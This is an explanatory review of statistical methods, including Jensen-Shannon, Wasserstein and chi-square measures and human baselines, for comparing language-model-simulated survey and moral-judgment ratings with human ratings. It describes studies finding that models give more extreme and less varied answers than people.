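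Rounding errors in software can make the Jensen-Shannon divergence infinite, even though it is always finite mathematically. When this happened, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) added 10⁻¹⁰ to every share and rescaled. Adding such a small amount has practically no effect on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it can affect the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### Four values for the same comparison

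Researchers use "JSD" for both the divergence and the distance. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language* (2020) and *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023), it stands for the distance. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), it stands for the divergence, with base-2 logarithms. SciPy's function returns the distance and uses natural logarithms by default. With natural logarithms, the largest possible divergence is 0.69 and the largest distance is 0.83.

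The same pair of samples can therefore have four different scores:

| | Human and Model A | Human and Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, base 2 | .32 | .45 |
| Divergence, natural logarithms | .22 | .31 |
| Distance, base 2 | .57 | .67 |
| Distance, natural logarithms | .47 | .56 |

If one paper reported .57 for Model A and another reported .56 for Model B, a reader who didn't check the formulas might think the models were equally good. Multiplying a divergence by 1.44 or a distance by 1.20 converts it from natural to base-2 logarithms.

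Taking the square root also makes small differences look larger. A divergence of .01 becomes a distance of .10. If researchers define agreement as 1 minus the result, the same model has an agreement of .99 using the divergence and .90 using the distance.

### Order and the Wasserstein distance

The unsmoothed Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on the order of the points on the scale. If every person answers 5, a model that always answers 4 and a model that always answers 1 both get the worst possible score, because neither shares any answers with the people. Equal scores are reasonable for a question about which party to vote for, but on a rating scale 4 is a much better answer than 1.

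Kernel smoothing partly fixes this because the smoothed curves for ratings of 4 and 5 overlap. With a bandwidth of 0.5 and reflection at the endpoints, the distance between all 5s and all 4s falls from 1 to about .57, while the distance between all 5s and all 1s stays at almost exactly 1. But the distance between all 5s and all 2s is also about .99, so the measure barely distinguishes a model that always answers 2 from one that always answers 1. A wider bandwidth would distinguish them better, but it would also blur the details of the distributions being compared.

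The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the ratings directly. It is the smallest average distance that ratings must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 1 point between all 5s and all 4s, and 4 points between all 5s and all 1s.

For whole-number ratings, the calculation needs only the cumulative shares, F(j), which are the shares of answers at or below each point j. If 10% of people and none of a model's answers are at 1, then 10% of the ratings have to cross the gap between 1 and 2. Doing the same for every gap and adding the results gives

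W = Σ |F_P(j) − F_Q(j)|,

where the sum runs over every point except the last. For the human sample and Model A, this is .10 + .25 + .10 + .25 = .70 points. For Model B it is .2875 + .1375 + .0625 + .3625 = .85 points. Dividing by the length of the scale, which is 4 here, gives a number between 0 and 1 that is easier to compare across scales.

The Wasserstein distance can never be smaller than the difference between the two averages. When all the movement is in one direction, it equals that difference and adds nothing to a comparison of averages. In the example the averages are equal, so the .70 and .85 come entirely from the shapes of the distributions. The Wasserstein distance, unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size, so moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as moving from "neutral" to "agree".

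Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance can rank prompts differently. Kim and colleagues simulated 1,511 Spanish internet users' answers to four questions about their attitudes to online advertising. One prompt contained each person's demographics and earlier answers, and the other contained a persona that the model had written from this information. Averaged over the four questions, the first prompt had the lower Jensen-Shannon divergence (.063 against .079), but the second had the slightly lower Wasserstein distance (.552 against .565). Neither prompt was clearly better, but both did far better than a prompt with no information about the person, which scored .408 and .990.

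In the puzzle study, by contrast, total variation, Jensen-Shannon distance and Hellinger distance all gave the same result. The models were closer to one another than any of them was to people. This agreement makes it less likely that the finding depends on the choice of measure.

### Which way the model is wrong

Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't show whether a model's answers are too moderate or too extreme. Models A and B are at similar distances from the human sample, even though one is too moderate and the other too extreme. A few simple numbers can show the direction of the error.

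The SD ratio shows whether the model's answers spread more or less than human answers. The endpoint share is the proportion of answers at the lowest or highest point. A third number, the effective number of categories, measures how evenly the answers are divided among the options. It comes from the Shannon entropy of the distribution, H, which *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* uses as a measure of uncertainty:

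H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x), and effective number of categories = 2ᴴ.

If everyone gives the same answer, the effective number is 1. If the answers are equally divided among k options, it is k.

| | Human | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD ratio | 1 | 0.39 | 1.52 |
| Endpoint share | .35 | 0 | 1 |
| Effective number of categories | 4.69 | 1.99 | 1.95 |

None of the three measures is sufficient alone. The effective number shows that both models in effect use only two categories, but it ignores the order of the categories, so the endpoint share or SD ratio is needed to distinguish two neighbouring categories from two opposite ones. A model that always answered 5 would have the same endpoint share as Model B, but an effective number of 1 and an SD ratio of 0.

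In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), Chapala, Mironov and Deng studied social desirability bias, the tendency to give socially approved answers. They paired the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a signed gap that measures whether the model overuses or underuses the approved answers. They counted a new prompt as reducing the bias only if both measures fell on an item where the model had originally overused those answers. A lower divergence alone could have come from an improvement unrelated to social desirability.

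### Pooled items can hide errors

A model's pooled distribution can match the human one even when its distribution for every item is wrong. In the previous section's example, the human shares from 1 to 5 are .05, .05, .15, .35 and .40 for one item and the reverse for the other. If a model swaps the two distributions, the pooled human and model distributions are identical and the distance between them is 0, although the distance for each item is .64.

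It is safer to calculate the divergence for each item and then average. The average still hides which items are wrong, so researchers should also report the spread across items. They should state whether they averaged divergences or distances, because the square root of the average divergence generally differs from the average distance.

The number of items also limits how far a result extends to other questions. Chapala and colleagues created 5,441 simulated respondents for each comparison but used only ten questions from the American National Election Studies. With so many respondents, sampling noise within an item is tiny, but adding more would not help the results generalize to other questions. When the researchers treated the items as the unit of analysis, most of the average effects of their prompts did not generalize beyond those ten questions.

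### The human baseline

Two samples of people from the same population almost never have exactly the same distribution of ratings. Because the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't be negative, these chance differences push it above zero instead of cancelling out.

If two samples of n ratings come from the same distribution over k points, the divergence averages about

(k − 1) / (4n × ln 2)

when n is reasonably large. On a five-point scale, this is .029 for two samples of 50 people, and the average distance is about .16. For two samples of 500, the average distance is still about .05. Running the model many more times removes only half of the average chance divergence, because the other half comes from the human sample.

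*Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) approximates the divergence's mean, variance and distribution in random sequences. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Stewart, 2019) explores corrections for the bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. One correction is the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with one observation left out at a time.

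A more direct baseline is the distance between two human samples that answered the same items. If there is only one sample, the researcher can split it in half at random many times and measure the distance between the halves each time. A model whose distance from the human sample falls within the range of these results is about as close to it as another group of people would be. The samples should be similar in size, because two small halves differ more by chance than two full samples do.

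Whether a divergence counts as large depends on the baseline. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that people and models gave to parliamentary text. With detailed labels, a combination of several models had a divergence of .39 from the human labels, compared with .35 between two groups of human labellers and .69 for randomized model labels. With broader labels, the combination's divergence was only .22, but the human baseline was .12, so the models were relatively further from human performance.

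*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* tests against chance by shuffling the shares across the scale 10,000 times and recalculating the distance each time. This can show that a model does better than a random arrangement of the same shares, while the human baseline shows how much better it could reasonably do.

A predictor that uses no information is also a useful baseline. In the example, assigning 20% to every point gives a Jensen-Shannon distance from the human sample of .16, far better than Model A's .57 or Model B's .67. Its average is 3, compared with 3.45 for the human sample, so a comparison of averages would have ranked it last. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) includes such a predictor in its experiments with adjectives and nouns, where it has an average divergence of .34.

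*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* applies the human baseline to simulated survey answers. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured belief in a just world, using six items with a total score from 6 to 36. The other measured the difference between their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. The study simulated the same 85 people with 252 configurations, which varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and the number of items in each prompt.

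To get the baseline, the researcher rescaled each rating scale to a length of 1, split the human sample in half 2,000 times, and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the halves each time.

| Scale | Between halves of the human sample | Average across configurations | Central 95% of configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | .05 | .19 | .04 to .36 |
| Gut feelings | .03 | .07 | .03 to .12 |

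On the original scale for belief in a just world, the average configuration was off by 5.7 points, while two halves of the human sample differed by 1.5 points. If anything, this comparison favors the models, because each half had only 42 or 43 people, and samples that small differ more by chance than samples of 85 would.

Some configurations fell within the human range, which for belief in a just world was .02 to .09 in 95% of the splits. But with 252 attempts, a researcher could find a good match just by searching, and it might not carry over to another scale. The correlation between the configurations' distances on the two scales was only .12, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. Researchers therefore need to test a configuration on human answers they did not use to choose it.

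### High agreement on one measure and low on another

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues got conflicting results from two measures in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026). They asked six models to reproduce a survey of 20 cybersecurity practitioners about how they handle security alarms. Each model simulated a group of 20 people ten times. The models' distributions hardly changed between runs. They were close to the human distributions by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the researchers subtracted from 1 to measure agreement, but most models matched poorly by chi-square divergence.

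The chi-square divergence squares the difference between the model's share P and the human share Q at each point, and divides by the human share:

χ² = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

Dividing by Q gives much more weight to errors on rare answers. Suppose 5% of people and 25% of simulated respondents choose one of two options. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is .06, which gives an agreement of .94. The chi-square divergence is .84, of which .80 comes from the rare option. The researchers converted chi-square to agreement with the formula 1/(1 + χ²), which gives .54 here. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models captured the general shape of the human answers but chose rare options too often.

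They describe chi-square as the measure of absolute fit, but both formulas compare the same percentages. The results conflict because the formulas weight rare answers differently and convert the result to agreement differently. With only 20 people, 5% is a single respondent, so chi-square can also penalize a model severely for chance variation in the human sample. The Jensen-Shannon score has the opposite problem, since it too easily makes a model's fit look good. On a five-option question, two groups of 20 from the same population would have an average agreement of about .93, so a model would need to reach that level to be as close as another group of practitioners.

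The Jensen-Shannon measure did not always give high agreement scores. The researchers also asked the models for the percentages in eight annual surveys of security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Agreement was low every year, and no better for surveys from before the models' training data ended.

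## Experiments on moral judgment: model ratings nearer the ends of the scale

The .95 correlation between simulated and human moral judgments mentioned at the start comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), by Danica Dillion and three coauthors. They compared people's ratings of 464 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to harming someone, with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The high correlation held across ages and genders. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), by Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, supporters of simulated respondents took this as evidence that models could replace human participants, at least in structured tasks like rating scenarios.

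The comparison described earlier, in which two OpenAI models exaggerated how good or bad people found 60 situations, comes from a paper by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. The models were text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4o. According to Ohio State University, the models' predictions differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models also rated neutral acts as better than people did. Exaggeration alone doesn't explain this, because stretching the human ratings away from the midpoint would have left the neutral acts roughly where they were.

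One model used only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The comparison is a little unfair, because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere, whereas a single answer is often a round number. Still, the first model must have given the same score to at least seven situations, and a researcher couldn't use it to find out which of those situations people consider worst.

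### Thirty scenarios, item by item

Schröder and colleagues published the average and SD of each item, which makes a closer check possible. They chose 30 of the 464 scenarios and wrote a second version of each with a different meaning. In their final sample, 374 people in the US rated either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models received the same instructions as the participants, together with some example scenarios and ratings. The researchers ran each query ten times. Their item-level results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Here are six of the original scenarios:

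| What the person did | Human average (SD) | GPT-4o-mini average (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Always paid debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 (1.46) | 3.70 (0.14) |
| Offered to help an elderly neighbor paint his house | 3.22 (1.09) | 3.36 (0.19) |
| Gave away his coat in cold weather | 3.09 (1.21) | 3.04 (2.47) |
| Copied a classmate's answers on a final exam | −2.24 (1.71) | −3.80 (0.17) |
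| Whipped his pony for breaking loose | −1.96 (2.04) | −3.58 (0.21) |
| Executed a squad of surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 (2.37) | −4.00 (0) |

GPT-4o-mini's average was further from zero than the human average on 29 of the 30 original items. The mean distance from zero was 3.77 points for the model's averages and 2.88 for people's. The exception was the coat item, where the model averaged 3.04 with an SD of 2.47. Nine answers near 3.8 and one of −4 would produce those figures, so the model probably answered at the wrong end of the scale once rather than giving more moderate ratings.

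The model's averages correlate at .99 with the human averages, and the slope of the model's averages on the human ones is about 1.3. A correlation this high is easy to get with these items because every scenario is plainly good or plainly bad, and no human average lies between −1.9 and 2.4. A rule that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would also correlate at .99 with the human averages. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence that the model can distinguish a bad act from a slightly worse one.

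The model's answers also varied far less than the human answers. The human SD was at least 1.01 on every original item, while GPT-4o-mini's was at most 0.26 on every item except the coat. The model's extreme averages explain some of this difference, because an average near an endpoint limits the spread. On a scale from −4 to +4, the variance can't exceed 16 − m², where m is the average.

For paying debts first, the model's average of 3.70 allows an SD of up to 1.52. That is slightly more than the human SD of 1.46, so the extreme average alone does not force the model's SD below the human one. It is fairer to compare each variance with the maximum possible at its average. The human variance was 23% of that maximum. At the same percentage, the model's SD would have been 0.72. The extreme average can therefore account for the drop from 1.46 to 0.72, but not for the further drop to the model's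 actual SD of 0.14.

The limit is stricter on most other items. On 22 of the 30, ratings with the model's average could not have had an SD as high as the human one. On four of those, the model gave the same endpoint in all ten runs. Leaving out the coat, the human SDs average 1.59 and the model's average 0.09. If the model's variance on each item had been as large a share of the maximum possible for its average rating as the human variance was for the human average, its SDs would have averaged 0.59. By this calculation, the model's more extreme average ratings explain about two thirds of the gap, and its near-identical answers from run to run explain the rest.

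Careless participants may have contributed too. One scenario describes someone shaking a crying baby so hard that it suffers brain damage. Human ratings of this scenario averaged −3.49, with an SD of 1.61. If nobody had rated it above zero, the SD could not have exceeded 1.33, so some participants must have rated the act as ethical. They probably misread the scale or clicked without reading, even though Schröder and colleagues had excluded people who failed an attention check.

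Careless answers alone, however, would produce a slope of 1.3 only if about 23% of the participants answered at random or about 11% reversed the scale. That seems too many for a sample that had passed an attention check, so careless answers probably explain only part of the difference. Real disagreement about how good or bad the acts are could explain more of it.

### Small changes in wording

The reworded scenarios look almost the same as the originals. In one original, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and in the new version, "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's only rose from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, the average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, but the model's only fell from 3.86 to 3.81.

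Across the 30 pairs, the average human rating shifted by a mean of 2.20 points, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B shifted by 1.18. Centaur, a version of that Llama model that other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to the human result, at 1.25.

The rewording also changed how the human ratings were distributed:

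| | Original scenarios | Reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from zero, human | 2.88 | 1.11 |
| Average distance from zero, GPT-4o-mini | 3.77 | 3.46 |
| Average human SD | 1.58 | 2.23 |

On the 30 reworded items, people's ratings moved towards the middle of the scale and varied more, while the model's ratings stayed near the ends. The model's average was further from zero than the human average on every reworded item. The extremity gap grew from 0.9 points to more than 2.3, mostly because the human averages moved.

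Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how similar the text is rather than to what it means. Dillion, who also led the 2023 comparison, and her colleagues offer a different explanation in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that some of the reworded scenarios, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", barely make sense. They asked people to rate how confusing the scenarios were, and Schröder's rewordings averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals.

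They then tested whether this confusion could explain the models' errors. The models' average ratings were off by 1.08 points more on Schröder's rewordings than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63. Also adjusting for the spread of human ratings reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap and with one as large as the original. The second adjustment is also debatable, because a simulation ought to capture how much people disagree. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that a wide spread may reflect real disagreement as well as noise.

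Their better evidence comes from 72 rewordings of their own. These changed who was helped or harmed, how vulnerable the affected person was, or whether the act was intentional, but remained easy to understand. The models' errors were only 0.08 points larger on these than on the originals, a difference that could easily be chance. So models can follow a change in moral meaning when the new scenario is coherent. Schröder's rewordings still show that simulated respondents can differ from people when a question is odd, because people's answers spread across the scale while GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same extreme answer every time.

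The models could nevertheless predict the confusion when Dillion and colleagues asked about it. GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at .81 with people's own ratings. Asking the model for a moral rating doesn't elicit this information.

### Moral choices and probabilities

Experiments without rating scales have found a similar pattern. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world decided what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models agree closely with the overall human preferences, but Takemoto (2024) found that the models' preferences were exaggerated, almost deterministic, and less graded than people's. Penn State researchers compared models with people on who should receive a donated kidney. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that the models oversimplified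 the decisions and did not express indecision as people did.

Newer models aren't necessarily more hesitant than older ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas that earlier researchers had written to be ambiguous. Each dilemma offered two actions, one of which broke a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They sampled 60 answers per dilemma, varying the form of the question and the order of the actions to keep a preference for the first option from affecting the result. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below one half. For most developers, newer releases followed the rules more consistently than older ones, often choosing to break them less than a quarter of the time. An earlier study using the same source of dilemmas found models closer to an even split.

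Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. They classified the human and model preferences as rule-breaking, rule-following or ambiguous (a probability between 0.4 and 0.6). The best-matching model from each of six developers agreed with people on 35% to 65% of the scenarios. Agreement on dilemmas was therefore much weaker than one might expect from the correlations for plainly good and bad acts.

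Sometimes an extreme answer follows logically from an earlier one. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, that a man and a woman worked at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each person was the doctor, before and after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Each model completed 420 sessions, and the researchers compared the results with answers from 294 people in an earlier experiment.

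In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a probability in light of evidence, then requires certainty. If p is the initial probability that this person is the doctor, and d and n are the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, the updated probability is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)n).

When n is zero, the result is 1 whatever the initial probability was, as long as p and d are above zero. If p is 0.5, d is 40% and n is 2%, the result is 0.95.

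The order of the questions strongly affected Claude's answers and had a weaker effect on people's. When Claude estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, it gave 100% as the updated probability in all 210 sessions. When those questions came last, its answers varied, with a median of 95%. Claude's earlier answers remained in the conversation, so an initial 0% made any later answer below 100% inconsistent. An endpoint answer in this task may therefore be good reasoning from the model's own premises, unlike a rating of −4 for an act that many people consider less serious.

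The models also evaluated the competence and morality of someone who had drawn the same kind of conclusion about a person's profession as they had. Both people and models condemned the reasoner for thinking as they themselves had, but the models did so to a greater extent.

### Are repeated runs a fair comparison?

Much of this evidence is open to the important objection that neither repeated runs of one prompt nor good predictions of an average should be expected to spread like answers from hundreds of people. Repeated runs are not a simulated population, and good predictions of an average hardly vary.

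GPT-4o-mini's answers in the study by Schröder and colleagues look partly like predictions of the average human rating. On one item, its ten runs averaged −3.98, which is impossible with only whole-number answers, so it must sometimes have answered in decimals. The example ratings in the prompt may have encouraged this. If the model was estimating an average, its tiny SD is not a fault. The extreme ratings would still be a fault, because the model's estimates missed the human averages by 0.89 points on average. The extreme ratings would make more sense if the model was giving what it took to be the most common answer, which can be at an end of the scale even when the average is not.

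Dillion and colleagues tested how much the method of eliciting ratings matters, using their 72 original and 72 reworded scenarios. In one condition, they asked each model for its own rating of each scenario 500 times at temperature 1. In others, they asked it to predict how a sample of people would respond, either by giving the percentage who would choose each point on the scale or by giving the average and standard deviation. In the latter case, the researchers used those two figures to build a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the ends of the scale. They compared the results with ratings from 727 people, a sample representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity.

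They plotted the human and model distributions as smooth curves but calculated the distances from the original, unsmoothed shares. The curves were splines, which pass through the share at each point and fill in the gaps between them. Unlike kernel density estimation, this doesn't spread each answer over neighbouring ratings, and the choice of curve had no effect on the reported distances. The average Jensen-Shannon distances from the human ratings were:

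| Model | Repeated runs | Stated average and SD | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .56 | .28 | .42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .53 | .29 | .35 |
| GPT-5 | .49 | .27 | .24 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .55 | .33 | .48 |

Repeated runs gave the worst results for every model, but a lack of spread alone would produce distances about that large. If half of the people chose one rating and a model always gave that rating, the Jensen-Shannon distance would be .56 with base-2 logarithms, or .46 with natural ones, even though the model gave the most common answer. A distance of around .5 from repeated runs is therefore poor evidence that the model's ratings are in the wrong place on the scale.

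Asking for a forecast roughly halved the distance for the GPT models. GPT-5 did best with percentages, while GPT-3.5 did much better when asked for only the average and SD. Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The forecasts of disagreement were also imprecise. Across scenarios, the GPT models' SD estimates correlated with the actual human SDs at between .32 and .53.

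The prompt for repeated runs asked for the model's own rating, so the poor match might have come from asking the wrong question. A second dataset helps rule this out. Dillion and colleagues used 36 questions about family values from the International Social Survey Programme, which covers 32 countries. This time they told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. With all countries combined, the Jensen-Shannon distance for repeated runs was still .47 for GPT-4.1 and .49 for Llama 3.3 70B.

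For Llama, the researchers tried personas based on the demographics of 500 real participants per country. This reduced the distance to .34, so some of the missing variation came from not having different people in the prompt. Stated percentages came closer still, with distances of .21 for Llama and .12 for GPT-4.1. The objection is therefore largely right about spread. Repeated runs greatly understate how much a model can predict about human disagreement, and even a separate prompt for each person recovers only part of what the model can predict.

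Dillion and colleagues' evidence is less convincing about extremity. They found no significant directional bias in the moral ratings from GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini or Qwen, and suggest that newer models may be less prone to systematic errors than earlier ones. But they tested whether the models' ratings were higher or lower than the human averages overall, so the errors can cancel out if a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low. In Schröder and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini overrated the good acts by 0.69 points on average and underrated the bad ones by 1.11, but its average error across all 30 items was only −0.15. A test for directional bias would not have found this error significant.

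The size of the errors is more informative. Across the 144 scenarios, the root mean squared error, which gives larger errors more weight, was 1.39 points for GPT-3.5, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B. Two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average, a slightly different measure, but not different enough to explain the gap. The newer models came closer to the human ratings than GPT-3.5 did, though these figures don't show how much of their remaining error comes from overly extreme ratings. To measure that, researchers would have to test good and bad acts separately, or calculate the slope from regressing each model's average ratings on the human averages.

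## Experiments on likelihood, language and emotion ratings

Moral ratings could be a special case, because developers train their models not to endorse harmful behaviour, and that training might push ratings of cheating or cruelty towards the end of the scale. There is less reason to expect it to affect answers to questions such as how likely traffic is to be bad after an accident. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) put 210 questions of that kind to people and models in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*.

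### Rating the likelihood of everyday events

The questions come from an older set of 1,000 commonsense puzzles in which the reader picks the more plausible of two outcomes. After "A drought occurred in the region", for example, the options are "The crops perished" and "The water became contaminated". Kamath and colleagues took 105 of these puzzles and split each into two items, so participants rated one outcome at a time. The puzzles' designers had tried to make both outcomes at least slightly plausible, so many of them should fall between impossible and certain.

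The participants, 328 native English speakers, rated items on a slider from 0 ("definitely not the effect") to 100 ("definitely the effect"). A guide under the slider showed what the numbers meant in words, with 16 to 34 meaning "unlikely" and 50 a "totally even chance". Each item had ratings from 25 to 30 people who passed the attention checks.

Eight reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, received the same items and guide. They included Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The researchers ran each item 30 times per model, so the human and model distributions had similar numbers of ratings.

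People and models received slightly different instructions. People first worked through five practice questions with feedback, and the practice page advised them to consider other possible effects because "some situations will favor more uncertain responses". This advice, which the models' prompt lacked, may have drawn human ratings towards the middle. When 30 new participants rated 30 of the items with a question worded more like the models' prompt, their ratings did not differ significantly from the original ones. The wording of the question is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between human and model ratings, but the practice phase could still have had some effect.

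### Differential entropy

To measure how much the ratings of an item varied, Kamath and colleagues used differential entropy, which extends Shannon entropy from separate categories to a continuous scale. If f(x) is the height of the density curve at rating x, then

h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx.

When the ratings are spread evenly over a range w points wide, the height of the curve is 1/w across that range and h is log w. So h is negative if the range is narrower than one point, whereas Shannon entropy is never negative.

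The researchers preferred this measure to variance because variance depends on how far ratings lie from their average. The difference is easiest to see with three invented samples (using natural logarithms):

| Ratings spread evenly over | SD | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 2.9 | 2.30 |
| 0 to 5 and 95 to 100 | 47.5 | 2.30 |
| 0 to 100 | 28.9 | 4.61 |

The divided sample has the highest variance, although its ratings occupy only a tenth of the scale. Entropy is highest for the sample that uses the whole scale. But entropy is the same for near-consensus around 50 and for two opposed camps, so it would be a poor choice for studying polarization.

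That weakness matters little here because the human ratings of each item had a single peak. Kamath and colleagues used Silverman's test to check for multiple peaks and found no evidence of them in any of the 210 items. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would have flagged about ten items by chance. Finding none suggests that the test was conservative and could have missed a small second peak, though it would probably have detected two large groups of raters.

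Because the distributions in these data have single peaks, a middling average usually means that many people chose middling ratings, rather than that high and low ratings cancelled out. Averaging alone therefore can't explain human mean-regression.

People still disagreed most about the middling items, and there was no item they closely agreed was of medium likelihood. This is partly because ratings have less room to spread near an endpoint. People also took longer over items with more disagreement. Kamath and colleagues take this as evidence that the disagreement came from difficulty rather than noise, but the correlation was only .31, so both could have contributed.

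### Agreement at the ends and errors in the middle

The models rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. Across all items combined, the human ratings had three peaks (very unlikely, about even and very likely), with many answers in between. The models' ratings had only the two outer peaks. GPT-5 gave middle ratings more often than the other models, but it still rarely gave values close to 50.

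On items that people considered very likely or very unlikely, the models' median ratings were close to the human medians. On items in between, the models' medians tended to lie well to one side of the human medians. The original moral scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used could not have revealed this because they were all plainly good or bad.

The Wasserstein distances (the average distance that a model's ratings would have to move to match the human ratings) were also smallest at the ends of the scale and largest in the middle. Some of this pattern would appear even if the models' medians matched the human medians exactly. Suppose that human ratings of one item are spread evenly from 90 to 100 and a model always answers 95. The distance is 2.5 points. If human ratings of another item are spread evenly from 30 to 70 and the model always answers 50, the distance is 10 points, even though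 both answers equal the human median. The errors in the medians show that the models' ratings were also centred in the wrong place.

As a human baseline, a new group of 30 people rated 30 of the items under the original procedure. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of .98 with the first group's. The two groups' medians matched across the whole scale, and the distance between the groups was about as small for middling items as for the rest. People disagree about middling items in much the same way from one sample to another, so their ratings of these items are not simply unpredictable.

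Every model was much further from the human ratings than the second human group was. Pooling the answers of all eight models reduced the distance but did not close the gap. Pooling may help partly because models differ from one another in ways that repeated runs of one model do not capture. In the word ratings that *Machine individuality* analyses, an average of 16.9% of the variance came from how particular models rated particular words, beyond any general tendency to rate high or low. Pooling adds these differences to the distribution, but they need not resemble the differences between people.

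The models' ratings also varied too little. Gemini 3's ratings had lower differential entropy than the human ratings on all 210 items, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than the human ones.

A model that fails to consider alternatives might give extreme ratings, since allowing for unknown causes is a reason to avoid 0 and 100. Dettki, Wu and Rehder give some support to this idea in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*. They compared people with more than 20 models on 11 tasks in which two causes could produce the same effect. People seemed to allow for causes that the task did not mention, while most of the models followed more rule-like strategies.

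But when Kamath and colleagues read 100 samples of the models' intermediate text in the likelihood study, they found explicit alternatives in 90. For an item about whether the owner of a bike with a flat tyre pumped it up, one model's text listed replacing the tyre and taking the bike to a shop. Gemini 3 also generated longer text for items that people disagreed about more, with a correlation of .50. The alternatives may have had too little influence on the final number. The text also may not accurately reflect how the model arrives at its answer, so it can't settle the question.

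The researchers compared low and high reasoning effort on the 30 items from the human baseline and found no significant change in any model's median rating of any item.

Kamath and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, on these items. Its answers were almost deterministic. At every effort setting, the median number of different answers in 30 runs was one, and the average differential entropy was below zero. If all the answers are identical, the true entropy is minus infinity, so the exact figures depend on how the software estimates the density curve. At the low and medium settings, every response was exactly ten tokens long, too short to include any real reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model, or the system around it, had classified the questions as too easy to need reasoning, and they excluded the model from their main analysis. Reasoning can differ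 between runs and lead to different numbers, so a model that answers directly lacks this source of variation.

### Why a higher temperature adds so little

The sentences in Brousse and Radpour's experiment suggest a high or low rating more strongly than the everyday inferences do. If even Mike can bake a cake, he is probably not much of a baker, but if only Mike can bake one, he must be good at it. The researchers wrote 30 sentences with "even" and 30 with "only", and 108 people rated the described person's ability from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same sentences 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale.

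| | "Even" sentences | "Only" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 2.07 | 4.31 |
| Llama average | 1.41 | 5.00 |

The model exaggerated in both directions, and it gave the maximum rating of 5 on all 2,400 of its "only" trials. The human ratings averaged 4.31, so at least 17% of them must have been below 5, and the true share could be much larger. The model reproduced none of these lower ratings, though 5 may still have been people's most common answer.

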